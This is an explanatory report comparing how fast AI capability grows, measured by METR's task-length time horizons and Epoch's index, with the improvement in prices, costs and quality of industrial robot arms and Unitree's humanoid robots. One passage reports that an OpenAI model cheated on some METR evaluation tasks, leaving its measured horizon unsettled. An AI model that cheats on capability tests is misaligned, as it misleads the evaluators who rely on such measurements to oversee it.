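# How fast robots and factory equipment improve compared with AI models

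## What doubles in AI and what can be measured in a machine

Factories make goods with industrial robots, machine tools and assembly lines. An industrial robot is a programmable arm that welds, paints, lifts or assembles. A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, cuts metal or other material to shape. An assembly line moves a product past a row of workstations until it is complete. Engineers have been improving this equipment for generations. AI models, the software behind chatbots and coding agents, are much newer, and by one widely cited measure, the length of the tasks they can complete has doubled every few months.

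A language model can plan how to assemble a gearbox, but a machine has to do the physical work. How quickly machines get better, cheaper and more numerous therefore affects how quickly advances in AI could change physical production. Comparing the two rates takes some care because AI researchers report doubling times, while robot makers publish prices and specifications in kilograms and millimetres.

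### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model by its 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

The procedure, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of self-contained tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success as a function of task length. If t is the human time for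 a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success drops off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The model succeeds on about half its attempts at tasks of that length overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

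In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The new estimates for OpenAI's models included 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Those for Anthropic's models included 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

### How fast the horizon doubles

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. METR calculates the horizon's doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the models' release dates, and the result depends on the year the fit starts from. The doubling time is about 196 days over the full series since 2019, 131 days starting from 2023, and 89 days starting from 2024.

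The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, its estimates for early models fell and those for recent models rose (GPT-5 gained 55%), and the doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing the 89-day figure. Later estimates are about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Four months is closer to METR's fit from 2023 than to its fit from 2024, so 89 days is best treated as the fast end of the range.

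METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through to the final figures. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

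METR's estimates are less reliable for models that can complete the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, estimating the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, it has few failures from which to estimate its limit. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that the larger suite was already nearly saturated. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

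A month later METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds tasks that are more open-ended and would take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on that kind of work, compared with "clearly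 below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The doubling times therefore apply to work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speed-up in programming and mathematics, where a computer can also check the work.

### Why a score in points has no doubling time

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score per model. The index covers a wider range of abilities than METR's tasks do, but it has no doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary. For example, an increase from 120 to 150 is 25%, but if 100 points were added to every score, the same improvement would be an increase from 220 to 250, which is less than 14%.

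That shift does not change differences in points, but they are comparable only if a point stands for the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability meets this condition. Lewis suggests that benchmark scores may be only ordinal, meaning that they rank models without measuring how much better one is than another.

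If researchers accept the index's points as roughly even, they can report a change in how fast scores rise. METR did so in November 2026 after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. This figure is the ratio of two slopes, each in points per year, and does not mean that capability doubled.

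Points on Epoch's index can be converted into a doubling time using METR's time horizons. The technology writer Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR had tested, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. By that rule, a rise of 15 points a year would imply three doublings a year, or one every four months. But uncertainty in the time horizon carries over to the rule, which is pure extrapolation for models too capable for METR's tasks to measure.

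### What a doubled task length is worth

Doubling a model's time horizon does not by itself double its value to the firm that uses it. Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. In the new fit, difficulty for the AI hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

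METR's tasks also lack much of what makes ordinary work hard. A computer can score them, they involve no other people or competing agents, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR's researchers listed these differences themselves, and Witkin quotes them in *Against the METR graph*. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong for software, where records from actual work also show large gains. On real research tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of the company's agents at 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs them.

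The tasks AI can complete in real work are still much shorter than METR-style estimates suggest. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, while a METR-style extrapolation gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time. The rest suggests that a time horizon in hours should not be read as hours of labour saved.

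Success half the time is also a low standard for a factory, where an assembly robot that dropped half its parts would soon stop the line. METR does not publish a horizon at 99% success, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It found similar exponential trends in other fields of AI, though at different absolute levels, and the trend in self-driving was slower.

### Four speeds of a machine

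A robot's payload, the weight it can carry, has a doubling time because ten kilograms is twice five. Speed has one too. Repeatability, which is how closely a robot returns to the same position each time, has a halving time, since fewer millimetres are better. But there is no standard way to combine these measures into one, and the value of an improvement depends on the job. Cutting the positioning error from 0.04 to 0.02 millimetres may win an order from an electronics factory, but it doesn't help a warehouse that stacks boxes.

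A claim that robots are improving quickly can also refer to changes in the performance of the best new machine, its cost, annual production (the number of machines made in a year), or the installed stock (all the machines in use at a given time). Shipments can double in a year without any change to the model, and a prototype's performance can double even if it never reaches a customer.

The stock of machines can grow in number without becoming much more modern. If factories replace a tenth of their machines each year and the total stays the same, new machines twice as fast as the old ones raise the average speed by 10% in the first year. By contrast, an AI company can offer a new model to all its customers on the day of release.

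### Quality-adjusted price and Wright's law

Prices offer a partial way round the missing common unit, since buyers weigh payload against speed and precision whenever they choose a machine. A quality-adjusted price is the price of a machine after correcting for changes in what it can do. Economists often estimate it with a hedonic regression, a statistical fit of prices to specifications. In a simple version,

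ln p = a_t + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + error

where p is the price of a model on sale in year t, the z's are specifications such as payload and reach, and the c's estimate how much more buyers pay for each. The term a_t then tracks the price of a machine with fixed specifications from year to year.

If a robot arm sells for $40,000 in two successive years, but the later version has added capabilities that would have raised the earlier price by 25%, its quality-adjusted price has fallen by 20%, because 1/1.25 = 0.8. The adjustment covers only the specifications in the data, so it misses any improvement that nobody recorded, such as the arm becoming easier to program.

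The price a buyer pays can part company with the unit cost, which is what it costs the maker to produce one machine. A firm may sell below cost to win customers, or keep its price up while its costs fall. Wright's law is about cost. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published it in 1936 from his work on aircraft manufacture: unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. In symbols,

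C(x) = C₀·(x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the number of units ever made, C₀ is the unit cost after x₀ units, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, is 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, it is about 20%. At that rate, a machine that cost $10,000 when its maker had built 1,000 would cost about $8,000 at 2,000 units and $6,400 at 4,000.

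Learning rates differ between products, partly because of how their makers design and build them. The law is also only an observed pattern, so a good fit does not prove that building more machines caused the savings. If production grows at a steady rate, costs follow the same curve whether they fall with cumulative output or with time.

### From growth rates to doubling times

A quantity that grows by a fraction r each year has multiplied by (1 + r)^T after T years. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

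T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

A price that falls by a fraction d each year halves in ln 2 / (−ln(1 − d)) years. At 10% a year, that takes about 6.6 years.

| Growth | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.03 | about 23 years |
| 10% a year | 1.10 | about 7 years |
| 18.5% a year | 1.185 | about 4 years |
| METR's time horizon, full series | about 3.6 | 196 days |
| METR's time horizon, later readings | 8 | 4 months |
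| METR's time horizon, since 2024 | about 17 | 89 days |

The same arithmetic shows how long unit cost takes to halve under Wright's law, which depends on how fast cumulative production grows as well as on the learning rate. If cumulative production doubles every T years, unit cost halves every T/b years. At a learning rate of 20%, unit cost halves in just under 13 years if cumulative production grows by 18.5% a year, and in about 73 years if it grows by 3% a year. To halve the cost every four months at that learning rate, manufacturers would have to multiply their cumulative production more than 600-fold in a year.

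## Prices and performance of industrial robot arms

Industrial arms have the longest price record of any robot. The Japan Robot Association has sales figures by type of job going back to 1978, and the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) has market values for some countries going back to 1985. Both records include revenue and units, so an average price is easy to calculate, but measuring how much the robots improved is much harder.

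### Average prices since 1990

Manufacturers received an average of about $31,100 per industrial robot in 2018 and $25,600 in 2024, according to figures from the market research firm Interact Analysis, reported in The Robot Report's *Global industrial robot market contracted 5.8% last year, reports Interact Analysis* (2025). The price fell 18% in six years, or 3.2% a year. At that rate, it would halve in about 21 years.

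Robot prices fell more after adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2018 and 2024, so the average robot became about a third cheaper in constant dollars, a rate that halves the price in around ten years. Some of the reduction came out of makers' profits. The Robot Report describes fierce competition in which many newer brands gave up profit for market share, so the cost of making a robot probably fell more slowly than the price.

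In mid-2025 Interact Analysis expected robot shipments to grow by 5% that year and revenue by 2.6%, which implies a 2.3% fall in the average price, to about $25,000. Shipments reached 549,555 robots in 2025, according to the firm's *Annual industrial robot shipments ‘will reach more than 760k units in 2030’* (2026). The firm still saw average prices falling but expected the decline to slow in 2026 as rising oil prices raised manufacturers' costs.

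Other reports from China point to a slower decline. The average revenue per collaborative robot, an arm that can work next to people without a cage, fell there by 7.9% in 2024 but by only 0.35% in 2025, according to Robotics 24/7's *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30*. Several Chinese makers of industrial robots, including Inovance and Efort, raised their prices in 2026, mostly by 5% to 15%, according to 凤凰周刊's *机器人“价格战”，快要打不动了* (2026), a magazine article on the end of the country's robot price war. A 10% rise would undo about three years of decline at the earlier global rate.

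Some parts became cheaper much faster than whole arms. The Chinese firm Laifual makes reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's high speed into the torque a joint needs. The average price of its reducers fell 29%, from 802 yuan in 2023 to 573 yuan in 2025, according to 凤凰周刊, which cites the company's filings. A shift towards smaller gears could explain some of the drop, and reducers are only one of the costs of an arm.

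*Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) assembles a longer record from the IFR's annual reports. It calculates the average price in each country by dividing the value of the market by the number of robots delivered. The average fell from about $112,000 in 1990 to $53,000 in 2019 in North America, and from $99,000 to $50,000 in Germany. The table below compares these averages with Interact's. None of the prices in either series is adjusted for inflation or quality.

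| Average price | Period | Total fall | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World (Interact) | 2018–2024 | 18% | 3.2% | 21 years |
| North America | 1990–2019 | 53% | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Germany | 1990–2019 | 50% | 2.4% | 29 years |
| South Korea | 1993–2019 | 45% | 2.2% | 31 years |
| China (IFR estimates) | 2007–2019 | 38% | 3.9% | 18 years |

The average price of a North American robot fell by about three-quarters in constant dollars between 1990 and 2019, halving about every 14 years. US consumer prices roughly doubled over the same period. The decline shows no sign of having accelerated. In current dollars, the average price fell 2.8% a year from 1990 to 2001 and 1.8% a year from 2010 to 2019.

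A country's average robot price in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. South Korea's average more than halved in 1997 and more than doubled in 1998. Germany's fell by 26% between 2017 and 2018, and Italy's rose from $103,000 in 1990 to $173,000 in 2008. Exchange rates cause some of these changes, because the IFR converts sales in local currency into dollars.

The average price can also change when people buy a different mix of robots, even if no robot changes in price. Suppose customers buy 100 large robots at $60,000 each and 100 small ones at $30,000 each, for an average of $45,000. If they buy 100 large and 300 small robots the next year at the same prices, the average falls 17%, to $37,500. Jurkat and colleagues note that the IFR attributes part of the actual decline in average prices to the growing number of small robots.

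The regional mix of sales also affects the average price. Robots sell for less in the Asia-Pacific region than elsewhere, and 74% of new robots in 2024 went to Asia, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025). That year the market shrank by 8.1% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, while shipments to Asia-Pacific fell by 1.1%. Some of the 3.6% drop in Interact's average price for 2024 may reflect Asia's larger share of sales.

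The average price itself is also uncertain. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* puts the annual market at a record $16.7 billion. Dividing this by the 542,000 robots that the IFR counted in 2024 gives about $30,800 per robot, a fifth more than Interact's average, if both figures refer to the same year. Both prices exclude integration, and the robot is only about a third of the cost of a working system.

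### The IFR's correction for quality

From 1990 to 2005 the IFR also tried to measure a quality-adjusted price. Five multinational makers reported the list prices and specifications of two clearly defined models. Jurkat and colleagues describe how the IFR turned these reports into an index.

The IFR's method divides a robot into three weighted components: the control unit (20%), mechanical parts that improve over time, such as arms, drives and sensors (40%), and parts that stay the same, such as casings and steel structures (40%). For the control unit, the IFR used the price decline in the US producer price index for computers. For the improving mechanical parts, it tracked four specifications, weighting payload at 0.2, repeatability at 0.3, the combined speed of the six axes at 0.3, and reach at 0.2. It assumed that costs rise in proportion to improvements in these specifications.

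Suppose a new arm carries 10% more, returns to its position 20% more closely, moves 10% faster and has the same reach. The weighted improvement is

0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 11%

The improving parts make up 40% of the robot, so the correction is about 4.4% of its price. The IFR added such corrections to earlier years' prices to estimate what a robot with 2005 specifications would have cost then.

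Before adjusting for quality, industrial robot prices fell by 40% to 60% between 1990 and 2005, depending on the country. With the adjustment, a robot in 2005 cost less than a quarter of what an equivalent one would have cost in 1990, so the price halved in less than seven and a half years on average.

Comparing the two results gives a rough measure of how much performance improved. If the price fell to 40–60% of its old level while the quality-adjusted price fell to a quarter, quality rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.4 in 15 years. That is a doubling time of 12 to 22 years, or somewhat less, since the quality-adjusted price fell to below a quarter.

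Much of that improvement may have come from computers. On a simple reading of the weights, if the computing in a 2005 controller had cost five times as much in 1990, the controller alone would add 80% to the estimated 1990 price. In that case, the mechanical parts could have improved very little.

The index also misses some improvements. It covers payload, speed, reach and repeatability but not energy use or the time between failures, so an arm that ran twice as long without a breakdown would count as unchanged. Because the index merges the four specifications into one figure, it cannot show whether one of them levelled off while another kept improving. The IFR dropped the index after 2005 because of the effort involved and problems with its compliance rules.

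### Robot quality in Japan

Japanese statistics make it possible to follow quality for longer. Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Robot Quality*, estimated how the quality of robots from Japanese makers changed between 1990 and 2018. They compared a price index corrected for quality with an uncorrected one, rather than looking at specifications.

They took the uncorrected prices from the Japan Robot Association's tables, which list sales and units for each combination of industry and application, such as arc welding in car manufacturing. Sales divided by units gives an average price for that combination. The tables yielded 8,266 such prices over the whole period, and the economists combined them into a single index, P. For the corrected prices they used the Bank of Japan's index for industrial robots, P*, which aims to follow the price of a robot of constant quality. Their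 measure of quality in year t is the ratio of the two:

quality_t = P_t / P*_t

If the average price of a robot falls by 10% while the price of a robot of constant quality falls by 20%, the ratio of the first price to the second rises to 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which means the average robot is 12.5% better. If the average price falls by 10% while the price at constant quality stays the same, buyers must be choosing robots that are 10% less capable.

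The difficult step is combining thousands of prices into one index. Robots for measurement and inspection cost about 12 times as much as robots for tightening screws, so a change in the mix can swamp everything else. Fujiwara and colleagues therefore built the index in three ways:

- They averaged prices or price changes, with and without weights for sales. Some versions kept only the middle 10% of price changes, to exclude extreme cases.
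- They used a regression to split each price change into a trend common to all robots in that year and a random remainder.
- They fitted a model of demand, in which a robot's share of spending depends on its price relative to the index.

This produced 12 measures of quality. Six are "narrow" measures, which limit the influence of extreme prices and changes in the mix. The other six are "broad" and include the effects of both. The table gives the average growth rates.

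| Quality per robot | 2000–2009 | 2010–2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow measures | +1.2% a year | −2.9% a year | −4.1 points |
| Broad measures | +1.0% a year | −1.2% a year | −2.2 points |
| All 12 | +1.1% a year | −2.0% a year | −3.1 points |

Fujiwara and colleagues put the slowdown at around three percentage points a year. In their results table, the row of differences mistakenly gives the 2010s growth rate for four of the narrow measures, without subtracting the 2000s rate. They therefore report an average slowdown of 3.3 points for the narrow measures instead of 4.1. The average across all 12 measures is 3.1 points, which still supports their overall estimate.

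Even in the 2000s, robot quality grew slowly compared with AI. At 1.1% a year, quality takes more than 60 years to double. Taken literally, the negative rates of the 2010s mean that the average robot in 2018 was about 15% less capable than in 2010.

Fujiwara and colleagues attribute the decline to the spread of cheaper, simpler robots. Their measure describes the average robot sold, so it can fall while the best new robots improve. The regression still shows a decline after controlling for shifts between industries and applications, but none of the methods can control for shifts within a category, such as a car plant buying a smaller welding robot than before.

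### How far to trust the Japanese result

The Bank of Japan's index stopped falling around 2010, while the average prices in the association's tables fell faster than before. The measured decline in quality comes from this divergence, so it depends heavily on whether the bank's index is accurate.

The bank does not publish the details of its quality adjustment for robots, but it publishes an overview for general-purpose machinery, the broad category that includes robots. In figures from 2008, the bank valued quality changes by production cost for 48% of the items it adjusted. For another 38%, it compared the old and new products directly, treating their quality as the same. It used hedonic regression for only 3%.

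Under the production-cost method, if a new model costs 5% more than the old one and the maker reports that better parts account for 3 percentage points of the increase, the bank counts those 3 points as quality and the other 2 as a price increase. The bank does not count improvements that cost the maker nothing. For example, a control program that made the arm more accurate with the same motors and gears would leave measured quality unchanged, even if customers valued it highly.

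If the bank missed improvements worth 2% a year in the 2010s, true quality was roughly flat instead of falling. But the slowdown would disappear only if the bank missed about three percentage points a year more in the 2010s than in the 2000s. That is possible if makers shifted their efforts from hardware to software, which the study doesn't capture, as Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge. The two sources may also cover different robots.

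Fujiwara and colleagues cite studies that found a similar slowdown in the prices of capital goods in general, but these studies add limited support if they rely on official price indices with the same weaknesses. The Japanese data are good evidence that the hardware of the average robot improved slowly after 2000, but weaker evidence that it got worse.

The IFR's index suggests faster improvement than the Japanese study, at 3% to 6% a year. The two cover different periods and use different methods. The IFR tracked particular models from leading makers and counted progress in computers as improvement in the robots, whereas Fujiwara and colleagues measured whichever robots customers bought.

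### Welding robots and assembly robots

An average for all robots also hides large differences between types. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, used Japan Robot Association data to track prices by application from 1978 to 2017. For each application, they added up sales and units across industries and averaged the results over five years. The price of welding robots fell steadily and substantially, while the price of assembly robots fell much less.

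The technology is part of the reason. Nearly all welding robots are playback robots, which repeat a sequence of movements that a person has taught them once. Spot welding in a car factory suits them well because the robot joins the same metal sheets at the same points on every car body. The average price of playback robots fell between 1982 and 1991, the years for which the association published the necessary breakdown.

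Adachi and colleagues also searched Japanese newspapers and magazines from 1975 to 1985 and found two important changes in robot design. Makers adopted numerical control, in which a computer directs the movements, and they replaced hydraulic actuators, the units that move the joints, with electric ones. Both changes help explain a fall in price during those years, but they do not imply that prices would keep falling at the same rate, because a maker can replace each kind of component this way only once.

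Assembly robots vary much more. In electronics, they include surface-mounting machines, which place small components on circuit boards quickly and precisely. In the early 1980s, assembly robots accounted for 76% of the electrical machinery industry's robot spending, compared with 7% in the transport equipment industry, where welding robots had the largest share. Car makers therefore gained more from falling robot prices than electronics firms did.

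These prices per robot are not adjusted for quality. A robot for placing components may have become much faster over four decades at a similar price, and a chart of average prices would not show it. Adachi and colleagues repeated their main analysis with an indirect quality adjustment and got similar results, but that analysis was about employment. The gap between welding and assembly robots is clear in unadjusted prices but less certain at constant quality.

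### What forecasters expected for 2025

In *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, published by the investment firm ARK Invest, Korus (2017) predicted that an industrial robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025 and that annual sales would rise from about 380,000 in 2017 to 3.4 million. Korus contrasted the predicted price with an estimate of roughly $24,000 from the Boston Consulting Group, which expected the cost of materials to slow the decline. ARK kept its forecast when it updated the article in January 2019.

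| For 2025 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Price, ARK | under $11,000 | about $25,000 |
| Price, BCG | about $24,000 | about $25,000 |
| Annual sales, ARK | 3.4 million | just over 600,000 |

The price outcome is the estimate above from Interact's figures, and the number of robots comes from IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). ARK's price forecast was too low by more than half, and its sales forecast was more than five times too high. Including the professional service robots sold in 2025, which the IFR counts separately, would raise the total to only about 850,000.

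The forecasters and Interact probably weren't measuring the same thing. Korus expected a fall of 50% to 60% to just under $11,000, so ARK must have started from a price between $22,000 and $27,500, whereas Interact's average for 2018 was $31,100. Korus also wrote that robot prices had dropped by roughly half in the previous decade. Of the five markets for which Jurkat and colleagues have prices in both 2007 and 2017, only China came close, with a fall of 44%. North American prices fell by 13%, and German prices rose. A worldwide average could still have fallen by half as sales moved to China, but that would reflect a change in where robots were sold more than a fall in the price of a given robot.

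Percentage changes are safer to compare than dollar amounts. Interact's average price fell by about 20% between 2018 and 2025, far less than ARK's 50% to 60%. Correcting for inflation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. BCG's dollar estimate was close to the outcome, but that may be partly luck if BCG also defined a robot's price differently from Interact.

ARK based its price forecast on Wright's law with a learning rate of 50%, much higher than the 20% in the earlier examples. Whether that rate was wrong depends on whether prices are adjusted for inflation. Without that adjustment, prices fell 18% from 2018 to 2024, which fits a 50% learning rate only if cumulative production grew by about 21%. But factories installed more than two million robots from 2021 to 2024 alone. If those robots added only 21% to cumulative production, makers must have built over nine million by 2018, which is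 implausible because only five million are in use today.

The price fell by about a third in constant dollars. This would fit cumulative production growing by about 50% from a more believable starting total of at least four million, so a steep learning rate is hard to rule out. Prices may also have followed costs less closely than before. Korus relied on robot makers' gross margins having been fairly stable, but competition later squeezed them.

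The error in the sales forecast is easier to explain. ARK expected lower prices to raise demand and higher production to lower prices further, so if either prices or sales changed less than expected, the other would too. It also assumed that demand would respond very strongly to price. In Japan, Adachi and colleagues found that a 1% fall in the price of robots raised their use by 1.54%. At that rate, even a price cut of 50% to 60% would multiply the use of robots by only three or four, while ARK forecast a ninefold rise in annual sales. The gap is large, although the Japanese estimate is only a rough check because it is based on differences between industries in one country.

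Korus thought that better capabilities could push sales even higher. According to ARK, robots had become eight times better at picking up and placing items since 2015. If those three doublings took place in the two to four years before publication, performance doubled every 8 to 16 months, far faster than any doubling time for the arms themselves. But picking is one task among many, and it depends on cameras, software and grippers as well as on the arm. From 2017 to 2025, annual sales of industrial robots grew by about 6% a year.

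## Prices and costs of humanoid and four-legged robots

Humanoid robots, which have a head, two arms and usually two legs, have become cheaper much faster than industrial arms. The best evidence comes from Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, China, that sells humanoid and four-legged robots. To offer its shares to the public in Shanghai in August 2026, Unitree had to open its accounts to investors, so we can compare its prices with its costs.

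### The case for rapid progress

Unitree sold its first five humanoids in 2023 for an average of 593,400 yuan (about $86,000). In 2025 the average price was 72% lower, at 166,400 yuan (about $24,000), close to the average price of an industrial arm. At that rate the price halves every 1.1 years, compared with about 21 years for industrial arms.

The cheapest models make the decline look even faster. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, published in March 2026, gives starting prices of 85,000 yuan for the medium-sized G1 humanoid and 29,900 yuan for the compact R1 Air. The R1 Air costs a twentieth of what the first five buyers paid on average for the full-size H1, launched in August 2023. Measured this way, the price of a humanoid halved about every seven months, almost as fast as METR's time horizon has doubled since 2019.

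Unitree earned a profit in 2025 while it grew, and its humanoids sold for well over twice what they cost to make. Its robots also became faster. Gasgoo reports that the A1, a four-legged robot from 2020, could run at 3.3 metres per second and that its 2021 successor, the Go1, reached 4.7. The H1 exceeded five metres per second in 2025.

### Price, cost and profit per humanoid

Unitree's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after paying for the materials, factory labour and overheads that went into the robots it sold. The average cost per robot is therefore the average price multiplied by one minus the margin. In 2025 the average price was 166,400 yuan and the margin was 63.18%, which gives a cost of about 61,300 yuan.

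The table combines reports on the company's accounts. Revenue comes from 张 (2026), *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*, a newspaper article on the approval of the share sale. Unit sales come from China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* and from Gasgoo. Margins come from 郑 (2026), *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, a report on the company's presentation to investors.

| Unitree humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
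|---|---|---|---|
| Robots sold | 5 | 410 | 5,217 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,700 | 166,400 |
| Gross margin | 87.7% | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Unit cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross profit per robot (yuan) | 520,200 | 180,600 | 105,100 |

Unitree's average price per robot fell by 427,000 yuan between 2023 and 2025, but its unit cost fell by only 12,000 yuan. Lower gross profit per robot accounted for the other 97% of the price drop. Unit cost fell 16% in those two years, and at that rate it would halve in about eight years.

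The eight-year figure is also uncertain because its starting year covers only five robots. Unitree warned investors against comparing that year's price and margin with later ones, because humanoids were scarce then and buyers paid more for them. From 2024, the price fell 36% in one year and unit cost fell 24%. At that rate, cost would halve in about 2.6 years. But this estimate uses only one year of data, and the mix of robots customers bought changed during that year.

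The number of robots is also slightly uncertain. In a public clarification, Unitree said it delivered more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, nearly 300 more than its accounts imply, perhaps because it records some sales after delivery. Dividing revenue by 5,500 would lower the average price by about 5%.

The unit cost of Unitree's robots excludes research and development, so the profit on each sale has to help pay for it. Unitree spent 50 million yuan on research and development in 2023 and 145 million in 2025, according to its prospectus (2026). Averaged over all the humanoid and four-legged robots it sold, that was about 16,000 yuan per robot in 2023 and 5,100 in 2025. Unitree could accept less profit on each robot partly because it spread this spending over many more robots, though doing so doesn't make each one cheaper to build.

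Price cuts that reduce profit also have a limit. If Unitree gave up all its gross profit, the average humanoid would sell for 61,300 yuan, about 1.4 halvings below the 2025 price. At the pace of 2023 to 2025, the price would reach that level in about 19 months. After that, the price could fall only as fast as the cost, unless Unitree sold at a loss.

### A smaller robot for less money

Much of the decline comes from a change in what Unitree sells. All five humanoids it sold in 2023 were H1s. The G1 went on sale in 2024 and quickly became the company's main humanoid, and in 2025 Unitree added the compact R1 and another full-size model, the H2. The G1 has a lower price, unit cost and margin than the H1, so its sales pulled down all three averages.

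A shift in sales toward cheaper models could lower the average price sharply even if no robot became cheaper. Suppose the H1 always sold for 593,400 yuan and the G1 for 150,000. If H1s fell from 25% of sales in one year to 4% in the next (invented shares), the average price would fall from about 261,000 yuan to 168,000, almost exactly what happened between 2024 and 2025. Unitree did cut its prices in 2025, by what it called a moderate amount, so the change in mix cannot explain the whole decline.

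The change in the mix of models sold also makes it harder to separate the effects of cost and profit. When a customer buys a G1 instead of an H1, gross profit per robot falls even if Unitree has not reduced its profit on either model. The 97% therefore includes both price cuts and the move to smaller robots, but it still rules out cheaper manufacturing as the main cause of the price fall.

Whether buyers now get more for their money depends on what they want the robot for. Universities and research institutes are still the main customers for Unitree's humanoids, according to Gasgoo. A laboratory that studies walking or balance may learn as much from the smaller G1 as from the H1, and pay less. But a smaller robot is less suitable for a factory that needs boxes taken from a high shelf, because its arms don't reach as far. Its body also has less room for strong motors and a large battery, which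 tends to reduce its payload and running time.

Unitree sells dexterous hands, which have jointed fingers for grasping objects, as separate components, so the starting price of a humanoid may not cover hands that can handle tools. A quality-adjusted price would have to hold reach, payload, running time and hand function constant. Dividing the price of an R1 Air by that of an H1 holds none of them constant, so the seven-month halving time is very weak evidence of technical progress. Running speed is a poor substitute for these measures, because a robot can run faster without being able to lift more.

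### In-house parts and larger volumes

Unitree's costs are low partly because it makes many of its own parts. According to Cheng's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*, these include motors, reducers, dexterous hands and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The company also assembles its own robots, while outside contractors do standard jobs such as mounting components on circuit boards and moulding plastic.

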